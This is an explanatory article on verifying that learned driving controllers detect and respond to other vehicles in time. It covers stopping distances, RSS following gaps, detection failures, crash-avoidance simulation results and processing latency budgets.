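# Verifying that learned driving controllers detect and react to other vehicles in time

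## What must a driving controller do, and how fast, to avoid another vehicle?

A learned driving controller is a neural network, or a system built around several, that turns sensor data or a list of nearby road users into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving and, increasingly, by trial and error in simulation, instead of writing out its driving rules. The idea predates modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands. Such controllers now do much more driving on public roads. The robotaxi company Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In 2024, the carmaker Tesla replaced the hand-written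 code of its Full Self-Driving system with a single network, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026).

Verifying a learned driving controller means showing, with evidence that others can check, that it meets a stated requirement. Here, the requirement is that the vehicle detect other vehicles and respond to them early enough not to hit them. How early depends on physics, which is the same whether a person, a hand-written program or a neural network is driving.

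### From sensor to brake

Suppose the ego vehicle, which the controller drives, is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a van on a motorway. The van changes lane, and a stationary car comes into view 90 m ahead.

Each type of sensor detects that car differently. According to Waymo, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies three-dimensional geometry. Cameras add information such as the text of a sign or the colour of a traffic light, while radar measures velocity and works through rain and fog that obscure a camera's view. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, so their software has to infer distance from images.

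In a traditional modular system, separate programs now run in sequence. A detection program finds the car in the sensor data. A tracking program links the detections over time to estimate the car's speed, which a single camera image does not show. In a tenth of a second the gap shrinks from 90 m to 87 m and the image of the car grows by about 3 per cent, so several frames may go by before the software can tell a stopped car from a slow one. A prediction program then forecasts where every road user will be over the next several seconds. The forecast for the stationary car is trivial, but the system needs the forecasts for the van and the traffic beside it to determine whether there is room to steer around the car. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and a control program converts them into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

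The cycle then repeats. Once the brakes act, the next images show a car approaching more slowly, and the controller responds to those images. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions change what it observes next. The state is the set of positions, speeds and other quantities that describe the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic at one instant. A scenario is a short traffic situation over time, including the road, the participants and what they do.

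An end-to-end controller handles the same event with fewer visible stages. Developers train it as a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path or action, and it need not detect other vehicles as a separate step. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of conditional imitation learning, which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Such a network need not contain anything that corresponds to "stationary car, 90 m". If it brakes, it does so because human drivers braked in training recordings that looked similar enough.

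The argument for giving up the modules is that information gets lost between them. Guan and colleagues argue that developers tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector can have a high average score, for example, and still miss a car that the controller must avoid. They also argue that the planner may work from a delayed or simplified summary of what the sensors recorded.

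In practice the two designs have become more alike. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) for unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's own path. Waymo trains these parts together, passing error signals back through all of them. "End-to-end" in this sense describes how the system is trained, as Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo uses a separate fast component partly for speed. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

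Verification depends on whether an engineer can inspect the system's intermediate outputs. If the software produces a list of objects, an engineer can check whether the stationary car was on it, and from what moment. But this evidence is weaker in a jointly trained system than in a modular one. Waymo's components also pass each other learned numerical representations, so the planned path may not have depended on the car's entry in the list.

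### Four ways to hit the car

A controller of any design can fail to avoid the stationary car in four ways. It may never detect the car. It may detect the car late, for example because the car looks unusual and the detector's confidence passes its threshold only at close range. It may process the sensor data too slowly, so that the result reaches the brakes too late even though the sensors captured the car in time and the software was capable of finding it. Or it may have the right information in time but choose the wrong action, such as braking too gently or steering into an occupied lane.

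Late detection and late processing look alike from outside the vehicle because both make it brake too close to the obstacle. They need different fixes, since better sensors or more training data may lead to earlier detection but do not help an overloaded computer. Engineers measure the delay as end-to-end latency, the time from a change in the world to the vehicle's physical response. They call a computation that finishes after its allotted time a deadline miss. An end-to-end controller with no object list has no intermediate output to show why it failed to brake, so it is also hard to tell whether it missed the car or chose the wrong action.

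All four failures can happen without a broken part. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, separate functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when everything works as built. A vehicle with no hardware faults or software bugs can still drive into a stationary car. The motor industry's standard ISO 26262 addresses component failures. According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022), a later standard, ISO 21448, aims to reduce known and unknown unsafe outcomes in systems where nothing has technically failed.

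### Stopping distance and time to collision

A vehicle that has to stop covers ground in two phases. During the reaction time $t$ it continues at its speed $v$. After that it brakes at a deceleration $b$. The stopping distance is the sum:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle in the motorway event travels 15 m before it starts to brake and 75 m while braking. It stops after 90 m, just as it reaches the car. On a dry road, 6 m/s² is firm braking but below the limit. The 0.5 s must cover everything from light first reaching the sensor to the brakes taking effect.

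Because the braking term grows with the square of the speed, a small delay matters more than intuition suggests. If the vehicle reacts half a second later, it travels another 15 m at its full speed of 30 m/s and has 60 m left in which to brake. The square of its impact speed is then $v^2 - 2b \times 60 = 900 - 720 = 180$, so it has a serious crash at about 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h, when it would otherwise have stopped in time. The same calculation can quantify the effect of each of the four failures.

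| What happens | Gap when braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Timely detection and full response | 75 m | none, stops at the car |
| Car never detected | no braking | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Car detected at 60 m instead of 90 m | 45 m | 19.0 m/s (68 km/h) |
| Response half a second late | 60 m | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |
| Wrong action: braking at 3 m/s² | 75 m | 21.2 m/s (76 km/h) |

The formula also identifies collisions that are not the controller's fault. If the van had moved aside only 70 m from the stationary car, braking at 6 m/s² could not have prevented the impact, even with no reaction time. Zhao and colleagues treat distinguishing avoidable from unavoidable collisions as one of the main difficulties of certification, since failing a test that no vehicle could pass is not evidence against a vehicle. Some regulators treat a collision as avoidable if a competent human driver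 would have avoided it.

Time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the stationary car 90 m ahead, it is 3 s. Safety requirements often set a minimum time to collision. In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) require a learned highway controller to keep its time to collision with any other vehicle to at least 2 s. They align this value with a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidance on collision warnings.

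At 30 m/s, a vehicle 2 s from a stationary car is 60 m away, but braking alone takes 75 m, so a controller that waited for the 2 s threshold before braking would crash. If the rule is instead that the vehicle must stay at least 2 s away at every instant, it requires more room than the stopping distance. With the same reaction time and the same braking, the controller has to start responding about 102 m away, and the vehicle comes to rest 12 m short of the car.

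Time to collision also misses the danger of following too closely. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, one 10 m behind the other, have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not shrinking, but the rear driver cannot avoid a crash if the front car brakes hard.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is an attempt to cover that case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in 2017 as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. Its best-known formula gives the smallest gap at which a rear car can always avoid hitting the car in front:

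$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its current speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if, in the worst case, it accelerates at the rate $a$ throughout that time. The third is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed, at the deceleration $b_{\text{rear}}$ that it is sure to achieve. The last term is the front car's braking distance at $b_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking the rear car must allow for. It is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

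If the front car is stationary and the ego vehicle does not accelerate during the response time, the formula reduces to the stopping distance, which is again 90 m in the running example. If the ego vehicle might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car appears, the distance rises to about 95 m.

The controller measures the two speeds and the actual gap, which it compares with the result. The other four quantities are assumptions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes one set of example values: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. With both cars at 30 m/s, these give a safe gap of about 70 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap rises to 81 m. If its braking has no limit, the gap is 126 m, the same as for a stationary car. Traffic could not flow normally if every driver kept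 such a distance, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. The choice is partly a social one about how hard a driver must expect others to brake.

The proof of the formula is based on the worst behaviour that the assumptions allow, in which the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and the front car brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. Hasuo notes that this step requires the rear car's assumed braking to be gentler than the front car's, since otherwise the gap can be smallest at some moment in between. The rear car therefore never hits the car in front if it begins its response as soon as the gap becomes unsafe and keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because the argument applies each time the gap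 becomes unsafe, it covers a trip of any length. A condition that stays true once it is true is called an invariant.

The proof does not establish that the rear car detects the front one. The response time $\rho$ starts when the gap becomes unsafe, so late detection or slow computation uses it up, and the controller cannot compute the gap to a car it never detects. RSS therefore requires the car to sense, compute and apply the brakes within $\rho$. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on the formula for driving functions offloaded from the vehicle, where response time is an obvious concern.

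A controller can also swerve to avoid another vehicle. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares the distance needed to swerve with the distance needed to brake. By a rough calculation, moving 3 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², with half the time spent building up sideways speed and half removing it, takes about 1.7 s. At 30 m/s, the car travels 52 m in that time, or 67 m including the reaction time, compared with 90 m for a stop. Swerving helps only if the next lane is free, so the controller has to detect more vehicles to use it.

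### Other approaches, other ranges

A following distance does little to prevent collisions with vehicles coming from other directions. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances. If each car is travelling at 20 m/s and does not accelerate before braking, they need about 87 m between them, using the reaction time and braking from the running example. If only one brakes, no distance is enough, because the other will still reach it.

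When the ego vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, it may be nearly stationary, so its stopping distance matters less than how long it will occupy the other lane. If the turn takes 5 s and oncoming cars travel at 20 m/s, the road must be clear for at least 100 m. A half-second delay between the last observation and the start of the turn adds 10 m. At 30 m/s, the turn alone requires 150 m. A controller that detects cars reliably only up to 90 m would pass the motorway example but could still turn into the path of an undetected car.

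Cut-ins, where a car from the next lane moves in ahead, are the opposite case, with a short range and a low closing speed. Suppose a car doing 25 m/s moves in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is doing 30 m/s. The time to collision is 4 s, and with the running example's response the ego vehicle can match the other car's speed using under 5 m of the gap. But if the other car then braked at 8 m/s², the RSS distance, again with no acceleration during the response, would be about 51 m. The gap is therefore comfortable by time to collision but unsafe by RSS, so a requirement has to specify which measure it uses. For cut-ins, the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, in the copy held by Lexploria, uses time to collision and relative speed, and counts only those whose sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

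A requirement must specify the scenario, the speeds and the assumed behaviour of other vehicles before anyone can check it, because no single detection range or reaction time makes a controller safe in every case.

### What a pass means

Testing puts the real vehicle, with its sensors, computer and brakes, on a track or a public road. A pass shows only that this vehicle, running this software, did not hit anything during those tests. In a comparison of methods by Zhao and colleagues, testing is the most realistic but covers the fewest cases for the money. Stopping for one stationary car at noon is weak evidence that the vehicle will stop for a differently shaped one at dusk. Driving more miles adds evidence, but slowly. A controller that crashes on average once in a million hours has better than a one-in-three chance of completing a million hours without a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues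 estimate that it takes about 30 million miles of driving to show a fatality rate as low as a human driver's, and 30 billion to show a rate a thousand times lower, with the count starting again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are well above the first figure but less than a hundredth of the second.

Simulation replaces the road, and often the sensors, with a computer model. Developers can test the controller against the stationary car at many distances from 60 m to 120 m overnight, without risk to anyone. A pass means that the controller avoided a collision in the scenarios they ran. It doesn't establish what would happen in the cases between them, or whether the model matches the real world. In an open-loop simulation, developers score the controller on recorded data that its actions cannot change, so they can check whether it would have issued a braking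 command but not whether the vehicle would have stopped. Checking that requires a closed loop, in which the controller's actions affect what happens next. Developers can also have a program search for a scenario that breaks the requirement, a technique known as falsification. Any counterexample it finds is a specific case to study and fix, but one may still exist even if the search finds none.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a requirement in every case the model allows. The RSS proof, for example, covers every pair of speeds and every safe gap, which no number of test runs could do. But the proof applies only to the model. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that strikes the front car and halts it at once, which the assumptions exclude. A more ordinary exception is a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking. The ego vehicle then needs 127.5 m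 to stop from 30 m/s, so a proof that 90 m is enough no longer applies. A proof about a following rule also doesn't show that a neural network obeys the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) therefore takes RSS through formal verification, refinement and testing in turn. For a learned controller, someone must also prove that the network's outputs stay within the rule and that the positions and speeds it uses are close enough to the true ones.

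## Why do learned controllers miss an approaching vehicle or fail to respond to it?

When slow computing is not the cause, a controller that hits a stationary car either failed to detect it in time or detected it and drove on. These two failures need largely different remedies, because a better detector does not help a controller that does not use its detections. In simulated crash tests of recent end-to-end controllers, most collisions involved a car that the controller had detected. However, those tests used city scenes and short distances, and detection is much harder at the range a motorway requires.

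### How detection fails

A distant car covers few pixels. With a camera 1,600 pixels wide and a 70-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m wide spans about 69 pixels at 30 m but only 23 at 90 m. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, measured the effect of distance on SparseDrive and UniAD, two end-to-end controllers that list the objects they detect before planning a path. They inserted a car on a collision course into reconstructed street scenes and counted how often each controller located it to within 2 m. SparseDrive did so in 99.5 per cent of unobstructed views at 5–15 m, 90.4 per cent at 15–25 m and 71.8 per cent at 25–35 m. UniAD's rate at 25–35 m was 65 per cent. With the running example's reaction time and braking, a vehicle that detects an obstacle 35 m away can stop in time only if it is travelling at 64 km/h or less, so even detecting every car at these distances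 would not be enough for the motorway event.

Some controllers have a short range by design. VAD, another end-to-end controller, covers only 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side, as Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues note in *NeuroNCAP* (2024). With the same response, it cannot stop for a stationary car from speeds above 58 km/h, however accurate it is within that area.

An obstruction can hide a car completely, as the van does in the running example, or hide only the part that the software needs. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) added a separate emergency brake to a learned controller. The brake estimates the distance to a car from the point where the car's outline meets the road. In two low-speed collisions, the estimate stuck at about 4.4 m while the gap kept closing. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that the ego vehicle's bonnet hid the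 other car's wheels. *Safe2Drive* (2026) devotes 15 of its 100 simulated scenarios to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users hidden from view.

Glare and darkness remove information from the image. Low sun can saturate part of the image, leaving a car there with no visible outline. At night a detector may have only a pair of tail lights to work from, and a broken-down car may show none. Simulated crash tests provide little evidence about performance in poor visibility. For example, the image generator that Ljungbergh and colleagues used could not reproduce rain accurately.

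Detectors can miss unusual vehicles because they learn a fixed set of classes. The detector in Hiratsuka and colleagues' emergency brake keeps seven classes, including car, bus and truck, and discards any detection with a confidence of 0.5 or less. An overturned trailer has no class of its own, so the detector may detect it late or not at all.

When the confidence hovers around the threshold, the car can be on the list in one frame and gone in the next. The tracking program then has to determine whether a new detection belongs to the same car, and if it starts a new track, it must estimate the speed again. The emergency brake needs at least six detections, at ten a second, to estimate how fast a gap is closing, and it starts over after a missed detection or a jump of more than 4 m in the measured distance. Collecting six detections takes half a second, and in the running example a delay that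 long means hitting the car at 48 km/h instead of stopping in time. In one of the simulated collisions, a jump in the distance estimate reset the track and delayed braking until about half a second before impact. Tracking software can also lose an object's history when its label changes, as happened repeatedly before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

A continuous track can still contain the wrong speed. From the gap $d$ and the closing speed $c$, the emergency brake calculates the deceleration it needs:

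$$a = \frac{c^2}{2\,(d - 2.5\ \text{m} - 0.4\ \text{s} \times c)}$$

The 2.5 m is a safety margin and the 0.4 s allows for delay. The brake acts when $a$ exceeds 3 m/s². For a stationary car approached at 30 m/s, it would act as soon as the car came within its 80 m range. If the software estimated the closing speed at 15 m/s, the brake would not act until the gap was 46 m. Even if it then applied its maximum braking of 8 m/s² at once, the impact speed would be 46 km/h. If the estimate were zero, as when the measured distance stays fixed at one value, the formula would give $a = 0$ and the brake would not act.

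Heading errors matter most for crossing and oncoming traffic. If the software's heading estimate for a car travelling at 20 m/s is off by 5 degrees, its forecast of the car's position two seconds later will be off by 3.5 m to the side, about the width of a lane.

### Misses that come in runs

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy per frame, which doesn't show whether its misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second and misses a stationary car in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the car for five frames in a row, or half a second, starting at a given frame, is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is $0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.066$, more than 6,000 times as high.

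| | Independent misses | Each miss followed by another with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per frame | 10% | 10% |
| Five misses in a row from a given frame | 0.00001 | 0.066 |
| Average time between gaps of half a second or more | about 3 hours | about 15 seconds |
| Six detections in a row from a given frame | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Real misses tend to cluster because images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, so glare or an odd shape that causes a miss in one will probably cause a miss in the next. Even if misses were scattered independently, a tracker that needs six detections in a row and resets after every miss would have no speed estimate almost half the time. A useful requirement therefore limits how long a detection gap can last and accounts for how the tracker handles it.

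Averages also don't show where the misses occur. SparseDrive's detection rate from 5 to 35 m was 96.3 per cent, but it missed more than a quarter of the views beyond 25 m. Most of the views were at close range, where the detector did well but where it may be too late to stop. The same caution applies to proofs that use per-frame error rates, recorded in tables called confusion matrices, as probabilities. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these proofs.

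### Errors that change the plan

Prediction errors of the same size can be harmless or fatal. Suppose the software forecasts that a car in the next lane will stay there. The error is harmless if the car turns away from the ego vehicle, but an equally large error may cause a crash if the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that reacts only to errors that matter to the ego vehicle's plan, which it identifies using the planner's cost function.

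A planner gives each possible future a cost, which rises when, for example, another car gets close or the time to collision falls. The prediction program samples many futures, which gives the planner a range of expected costs for each moment ahead. When that moment arrives, the monitor calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it ranks near the top of the expected range.

Because the method depends only on ranking, its error rates have simple bounds. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the top 5 per cent of the predicted distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as all of 59 samples. A false alarm then requires all 59 samples to miss the top 5 per cent, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 per cent. The proof gives a similar bound for missed anomalies, but the two bounds sum to 1, so the proof cannot guarantee that both rates are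 low.

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,568 forecast periods from nuPlan, a driving dataset with simulated reactive traffic. They labelled 3.5 per cent of the periods as containing a harmful error. At its best setting, the monitor had a false-positive rate of 8.4 per cent and a false-negative rate of 7.9 per cent. The rates were 45.9 and 24.5 per cent for a monitor that looked for statistically unlikely movements without weighting them by their effect on the plan. However, harmful errors were so rare that even the better monitor would raise about five false alarms for every two real ones. When the researchers used the theory alone to set it to miss no more than 5 per cent of anomalies, it missed 13.9 per cent of the errors that people had labelled harmful. Those labels did not match the top 5 per cent of costs.

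The monitor also raises no alarm for a car that the perception software never detects, because it calculates the actual cost from the positions that the software reports. Later work on crash avoidance does cover this case, using a cruder measure of how often the controller detects the car it is about to hit. This measure requires the car's true position, so it suits simulation better than the road. The same check works for forecasts. In the tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, VAD detected an oncoming car 15–25 m away 97 per cent of the time, but correctly forecast its position three seconds later only 69 per cent of the time.

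### Detecting a car and hitting it anyway

Those tests, known as NeuroNCAP, showed early on that good detection does not guarantee a response. Ljungbergh and colleagues took 14 recorded sequences from nuScenes, a widely used dataset of city driving, and trained a neural network to generate camera images of each scene from new positions. They then added a car that was stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side. If the ego vehicle did nothing, it would crash after about four seconds. In each cycle of the simulation, the simulator generated images, the controller planned a path, and a vehicle model moved the ego vehicle along that path. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations. A controller scored five points for avoiding the collision and up to four for reducing the impact speed.

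UniAD, without a final step that adjusts its planned path, hit the stationary car in 87.8 per cent of runs and the oncoming car in 98.4 per cent. The researchers also tested a simple rule that used UniAD's detections and braked for any object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m to either side of the vehicle's centre line. This rule hit the stationary car in only 9.6 per cent of runs. UniAD's detections therefore contained the information it needed, but its planned path did not reflect it.

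The rule cannot replace a controller because it crashed in every head-on and crossing run. With the running example's response, it also could not stop for a stationary car from speeds above 65 km/h. UniAD's adjustment step, which moves the path away from detected objects, cut its collisions with stationary cars to 34.8 per cent. But because the step shifts each point on the path separately, it sometimes steered the vehicle into the other car and accelerated just before impact.

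Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, repeated the diagnosis on a newer controller, DiffusionDrive, and found that it had detected the other car in 95.9 per cent of its collisions. They conclude that planning is the main problem, but their definition of detection is generous. The controller had to find the car in only half of the frames between 5 and 35 m, so a car that it detected only intermittently, or first detected at 20 m, could count as detected. The average detection rate was 87 per cent, which suggests that few cases were so marginal, but some of the failures attributed to planning may have been late detections.

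### Why the response is missing

Learned controllers fail in these situations partly because their training data contain so few emergencies. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of driving time, or about one second per hour. At that rate, the nuScenes dataset, with 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, would contain at most about six seconds of emergencies. Learning to handle them would barely improve how well a network imitates the recordings, which is what it is trained to do.

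A network trained to imitate human drivers can also learn to rely on something that accompanies braking, such as recent deceleration, instead of its cause, the car ahead. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this type of failure in 2019 as causal confusion. Suppose a human driver brakes for three seconds, recorded at 10 frames a second. A network that repeats what the vehicle was doing a tenth of a second earlier gets 29 of the 30 frames right. It fails only on the frame in which braking begins, which is the one that matters. When the network drives, no human starts the braking, so it has no braking to repeat.

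Open-loop tests reward this shortcut. According to *VLGA* (2026), a controller can achieve a low path error on nuScenes by extrapolating the vehicle's current motion, without understanding the scene. Results collected in *ColaVLA* (2025) are consistent with this: UniAD's average error falls from 1.03 m to 0.46 m when it receives data on the ego vehicle's own motion. When Hiratsuka and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, their baseline controller's error at the end of a 2.5-second path rose from 1.03 m to only 1.41 m. They take the increase as evidence that the images strongly influence the plan. The result is also evidence that a controller can score well on recorded data without seeing the road, given its own motion and a target point on the route.

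In closed-loop simulation, the same controller hit something ahead of it in about 30 per cent of runs. In 68 per cent of those collisions, its last plan included no slowing. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that it relied on its own motion. To fix this, they retrained a version of the controller while randomly withholding its motion history, but it still had a front collision in 31 per cent of runs. The retraining was short and left the current speed among the inputs, so this kind of causal confusion remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

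In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. This avoids copying, but the controller's behaviour depends on how the reward is set. Suppose a controller gains one point per metre travelled and loses 100 for a crash. If stopping means travelling 60 m less, it gives a higher expected reward only when the probability of a crash is above 60 per cent. A much larger penalty would make the controller brake sooner, but also brake unnecessarily more often.

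A reward can discourage braking even if it has no term for progress. The reward in *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) has terms for staying close to the recorded path, moderate steering and moderate acceleration, but none for collisions. Its acceleration term gives credit only for acceleration or braking below 6 m/s², so a controller that brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a crash loses that credit. The controller trained with this reward crashed in 59.4 per cent of NeuroNCAP runs. It is unclear how much the reward contributed to those crashes, because the main comparison of versions with and without reinforcement learning uses open-loop error.

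### Crash-avoidance results since 2024

Newer controllers crash less often in NeuroNCAP, but the published figures are hard to compare. For SparseDrive before any retraining, *ColaVLA* lists a collision rate of 93.9 per cent, Theocharous and colleagues report 52.7 per cent, and Seyam and colleagues report 28.0 per cent. That spread is larger than any improvement these sources report for SparseDrive, so only comparisons within one source are reliable.

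| Controller | Source | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule, UniAD's detections | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| UniAD, no path adjustment | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, with path adjustment | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning-VLA, 7-billion-parameter version | *Reasoning-VLA* | 59.8% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 59.4% |
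| ColaVLA | *ColaVLA* | 32.3% | 51.6% | 26.4% | 36.8% |
| SparseDrive, before retraining | Theocharous and colleagues | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after retraining | Theocharous and colleagues | 19.7% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| DiffusionDrive, before retraining | Seyam and colleagues | – | – | – | 37.5% |
| DiffusionDrive, after retraining | Seyam and colleagues | – | – | – | 19.2% |

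Several of these controllers, including Reasoning-VLA and ColaVLA, build on vision-language models in the hope that general knowledge of the world will help in situations that driving data lack. *ImagiDrive* (2025), which generates images of possible futures and plans with them, beat an earlier vision-language controller, ImpromptuVLA, on every measure except head-on collisions. The gains are real, but crash rates remain high. ColaVLA's gain is also uncertain, because the figure is 42.5 per cent in the paper's text but 36.8 in its table. The same table lists BridgeAD, a controller without a language model, at 44.3 per cent with path adjustment, so such results are possible without one.

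Retraining controllers on artificial emergencies has produced larger improvements. Theocharous and colleagues generated 100 collision-course scenarios from ordinary recordings, each with a safe response for the controller to imitate. They retrained only the planning layers, leaving the perception layers fixed. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, while its rate of detecting the other car rose only from 93.5 to 96.7 per cent. The drop in collisions after retraining the planning layers is better evidence of a planning problem than a count of detected cars.

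The researchers also tested whether the controller merely lacked suitable paths to choose from. SparseDrive starts from 18 typical paths when it plans, and they added nine evasive ones. Without retraining, the collision rate rose to 57 per cent. It fell only after the controller was retrained with the new paths. That lower rate may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the stage of training with the best closed-loop results. SparseDrive also became less accurate in ordinary driving. Its error three seconds ahead on nuScenes rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m.

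Open-loop accuracy was a poor predictor of crash avoidance for both UniAD and SparseDrive. On artificial emergencies that UniAD had not trained on, its path error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m, but its closed-loop collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. SparseDrive's path error on the same emergencies increased, although it crashed far less.

Seyam and colleagues designed emergencies for one controller at a time. They copied its planning layers, fed them true positions instead of images, and searched for movements of another car that would make the planned path lead to a collision. They discarded cases in which no escape was possible after a one-second reaction time. Retraining on 50 such scenes roughly halved the collision rates of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 percentage points when it trained on scenes designed for it, but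 by only 6.7 when it trained on those designed for SparseDrive. Controllers apparently have different weaknesses, so a fixed set of emergencies may train or test one much better than another.

*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) points out that NeuroNCAP measures whether a controller avoids the collision but not whether it follows its route. AlpaSim, the simulator that Hiratsuka and colleagues used, gives no points for a run in which the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path. Their emergency brake reduced the average number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11 out of 150. In the first set of runs, however, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 25. AlpaSim does not count these collisions as the controller's fault. The researchers had also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may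 do less well on others.

Half of the 12 at-fault collisions left in that first set involved obstacles about 2 m to one side. The brake checked only a strip extending 1.3 m on either side of the planned path, and these obstacles stayed outside it until it was too late. An earlier setting, with a wider strip and a lower threshold for braking, would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded front collisions. It would also have braked in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong, mostly for cars parked at the kerb.

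## How do processing delays turn a correct detection into a collision?

A controller can detect a stationary car in the first image that shows it and still hit the car, because the ego vehicle keeps moving while the software computes. At 30 m/s, it covers 3 m every tenth of a second. The running example allows 0.5 s from the car's appearance until the brakes take effect. Developers who time only the neural network miss some of the delays that use up this time.

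### Where the time goes

A car that comes into view just after the camera takes a frame does not appear in the data until the next frame. The camera then needs a few milliseconds to expose the image, and longer at night. The detection network processes the image, and a fusion program combines the result with data from the other sensors, which may mean waiting for the slowest of them. The planner often runs on its own timer, so a detection that arrives just after a cycle starts has to wait for the next one. Once the planner commands braking, the brakes need time to build up pressure.

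Suppose perception (exposure, inference and fusion) takes 80 ms, planning takes 50 ms and actuation takes 100 ms, for a total of 230 ms. If the camera and the planner each run at 10 Hz and are not synchronised, each can add as much as 100 ms of waiting.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest | Longest, in metres at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0 ms | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Perception | 80 ms | 80 ms | 2.4 m |
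| Waiting for the planner | 0 ms | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Planning | 50 ms | 50 ms | 1.5 m |
| Actuation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Total | 230 ms (6.9 m) | 430 ms | 12.9 m |

Timing each program separately and adding up the results would underestimate the distance by up to 6 m. In the running example, the longest delay leaves 70 ms to spare, less than one frame. If the system also drops a frame, the response takes 530 ms and the vehicle hits the car at 12 km/h. With two dropped frames, it hits the car at 25 km/h.

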